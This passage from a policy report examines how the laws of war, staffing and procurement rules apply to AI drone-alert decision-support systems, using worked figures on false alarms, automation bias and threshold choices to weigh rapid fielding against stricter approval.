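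The Pentagon's independent test office has also lost staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office, which handles operational testing, to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year and greater efficiency. Staffing has since partly recovered. The cut matters for alert systems because the office oversees tests of how equipment performs with its users in realistic conditions.

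### How the laws of war apply to advice

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state must determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

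Software that only gives advice is hard to place in these categories. One lawyer might say it is not a weapon and needs no review, while another might treat it as part of the weapon it supports. A third could call it part of a new method of warfare, because it changes how a force chooses its targets. This last reading makes most sense when staff attack much of what the software recommends. The reviewer would then have to examine the expected threshold, workload and human checks, because units using the same software could differ in how carefully they make decisions.

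Even when no weapons review takes place, people who plan or decide on an attack have their own legal duties. The duty of distinction forbids them to direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. The duty of precaution requires them to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is lawful. Under the 95% setting, only 2.6% of alerts are correct, so an alert alone cannot meet this requirement. The crew should call the pilot or point a camera at the aircraft if there is time.

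What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including how much time the crew has. But the commander's own choices may cause some of the time pressure, for example by lowering the threshold until alerts arrive faster than the crew can check them. The treaty does not prescribe a threshold or a staffing level, but a lawyer could reasonably ask whether a different threshold or an additional reviewer was feasible.

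The treaty also requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. When Britain ratified it, the government stated that this rule applies only where substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. A 97% chance that an alert is false is substantial doubt by any ordinary standard. It is less clear whether substantial doubt remains after two independent reviewers have raised the share of correct alerts to 68%, because the law sets no percentage at which doubt ends. An armed force therefore has to set its own standard of identification and ensure that its threshold and checks can meet it.

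Blanchard and Bruun find that the law leaves open the broader question of how far people may rely on software when they make these legal assessments. They worry that automation bias could turn a person into a passive approver. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, holds that AI should support, not replace, the people who make such judgements. That principle is sound, but a reviewer who approves each alert in a few seconds could appear to satisfy it.

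Neither the review requirement nor the duty of precaution obliges anyone to tell operators the threshold or log false alarms, but omitting either step would make the duties harder to carry out. An officer who does not know how often alerts are correct cannot judge how much more checking an alert needs.

### Proposals to fill the gaps

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for international policy. States could add decision support to their existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach to it. They think the similarities and differences between decision support systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of these, so the choice will have to reflect what states and institutions are willing to do.

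The existing talks include experts on human control and the laws of war but concentrate on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Separate talks could spend more time on overreliance and on how staff prepare target lists, though states would first have to agree to hold them. An agreement from either set of talks is unlikely to specify a numerical threshold, because the right one depends on the sensor, the traffic and the crew. States might find it easier to agree that each force should approve its thresholds, disclose them to operators and measure the results.

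CSET's proposals deal more directly with the people who use the software, recommending operator qualification, recurring certification and records of AI incidents. Qualification could test whether operators understand the difference between the false alarm rate and the share of alerts that are false. Recurring certification could reveal that skills have slipped or that training no longer matches the current software, but it would do little about overload unless the test included a realistic number of alerts and other duties.

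The term "incident" also needs a careful definition. If it means an accident or a malfunction, a unit would record a strike on a civilian aircraft but not the thousands of false alarms its crew correctly rejected. Writing a report on each of the 3,580 false alarms would overwhelm the crew, so the system should count alerts and decisions automatically, and staff should investigate a sample. Staff would also need to record missed drones, because a log of false alarms alone would encourage commanders to raise the threshold.

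CSET also proposes that individual units have responsible AI officers, similar to the officers who run military safety programmes, to pass on guidance and report incidents. The British ministry reports early success with such officers, who can refer problems to a senior officer. Long before an annual statement reached headquarters, one of them could notice that a crew had stopped opening alerts. To be useful, the officer would need access to the alert records and the authority to ask for a higher threshold or more staff.

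Contracts can support these changes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that recent reforms have made British procurement faster but may not have addressed what is distinctive about AI. It recommends a stronger market for outside assurance and contracts that reflect how AI works. For an alert system, a contract could require the supplier to provide the raw scores, give notice before an update and let the force set the threshold itself. Without the scores, the buyer may be unable to work out how a different threshold would perform.

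### Speed, flexibility and stricter approval

Defence leaders have a serious argument for adopting AI quickly. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from the UK Ministry of Defence's senior leaders, warns that Britain will lose its advantage if it adopts AI more slowly than its adversaries. It draws on Ukraine's experience and promises faster delivery to front-line forces. If a base comes under drone attack while officials are still studying its new alert system, people may die whom the system could have saved.

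The rules also need to be flexible, because an official in the capital cannot sensibly approve every adjustment to a threshold. Enemies change their equipment, so a long approval process for each software update could leave a base with a detector designed for older drones.

The case for stricter approval is that a poorly supervised system can be worse than none. Suppose a crew without the software stops 50 of 100 drones and shoots down 5 harmless aircraft. With the software, the well-staffed base described earlier stops 86 drones and shoots down 10 harmless aircraft, while the short-staffed one stops 28 and shoots down 120. If losing an aircraft is as bad as missing a drone, the software yields a net gain of 31 at the first base and a net loss of 137 at the second. A commander who cannot tell which of the two a base resembles should field the software untested only if the chance that it resembles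 the well-staffed one is above about 82%.

A short trial with the actual crew could settle much of that uncertainty. According to the British letter, all major exercises will include AI and staff will record the lessons, which would give forces regular opportunities for such trials. The ministry also plans to explore ways to evaluate models rapidly with the government's AI Security Institute. Rapid evaluation would help with updates, but it could not replace an exercise in which the crew has to deal with the alerts.

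The same letter calls for a cultural shift away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI". Leaders have good reason to discourage staff from rejecting useful tools out of habit. But the West Point cadets, who tended to doubt that AI is more accurate than people, accepted wrong advice less often than the civilians did. Managers who reward staff for using AI should therefore also reward them for rejecting bad alerts, or they may weaken the human check that makes a low alert threshold acceptable.

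Approving a range of thresholds in advance, which a safety case allows, would keep most of the speed. Only settings with no evidence yet about the crew would have to wait.
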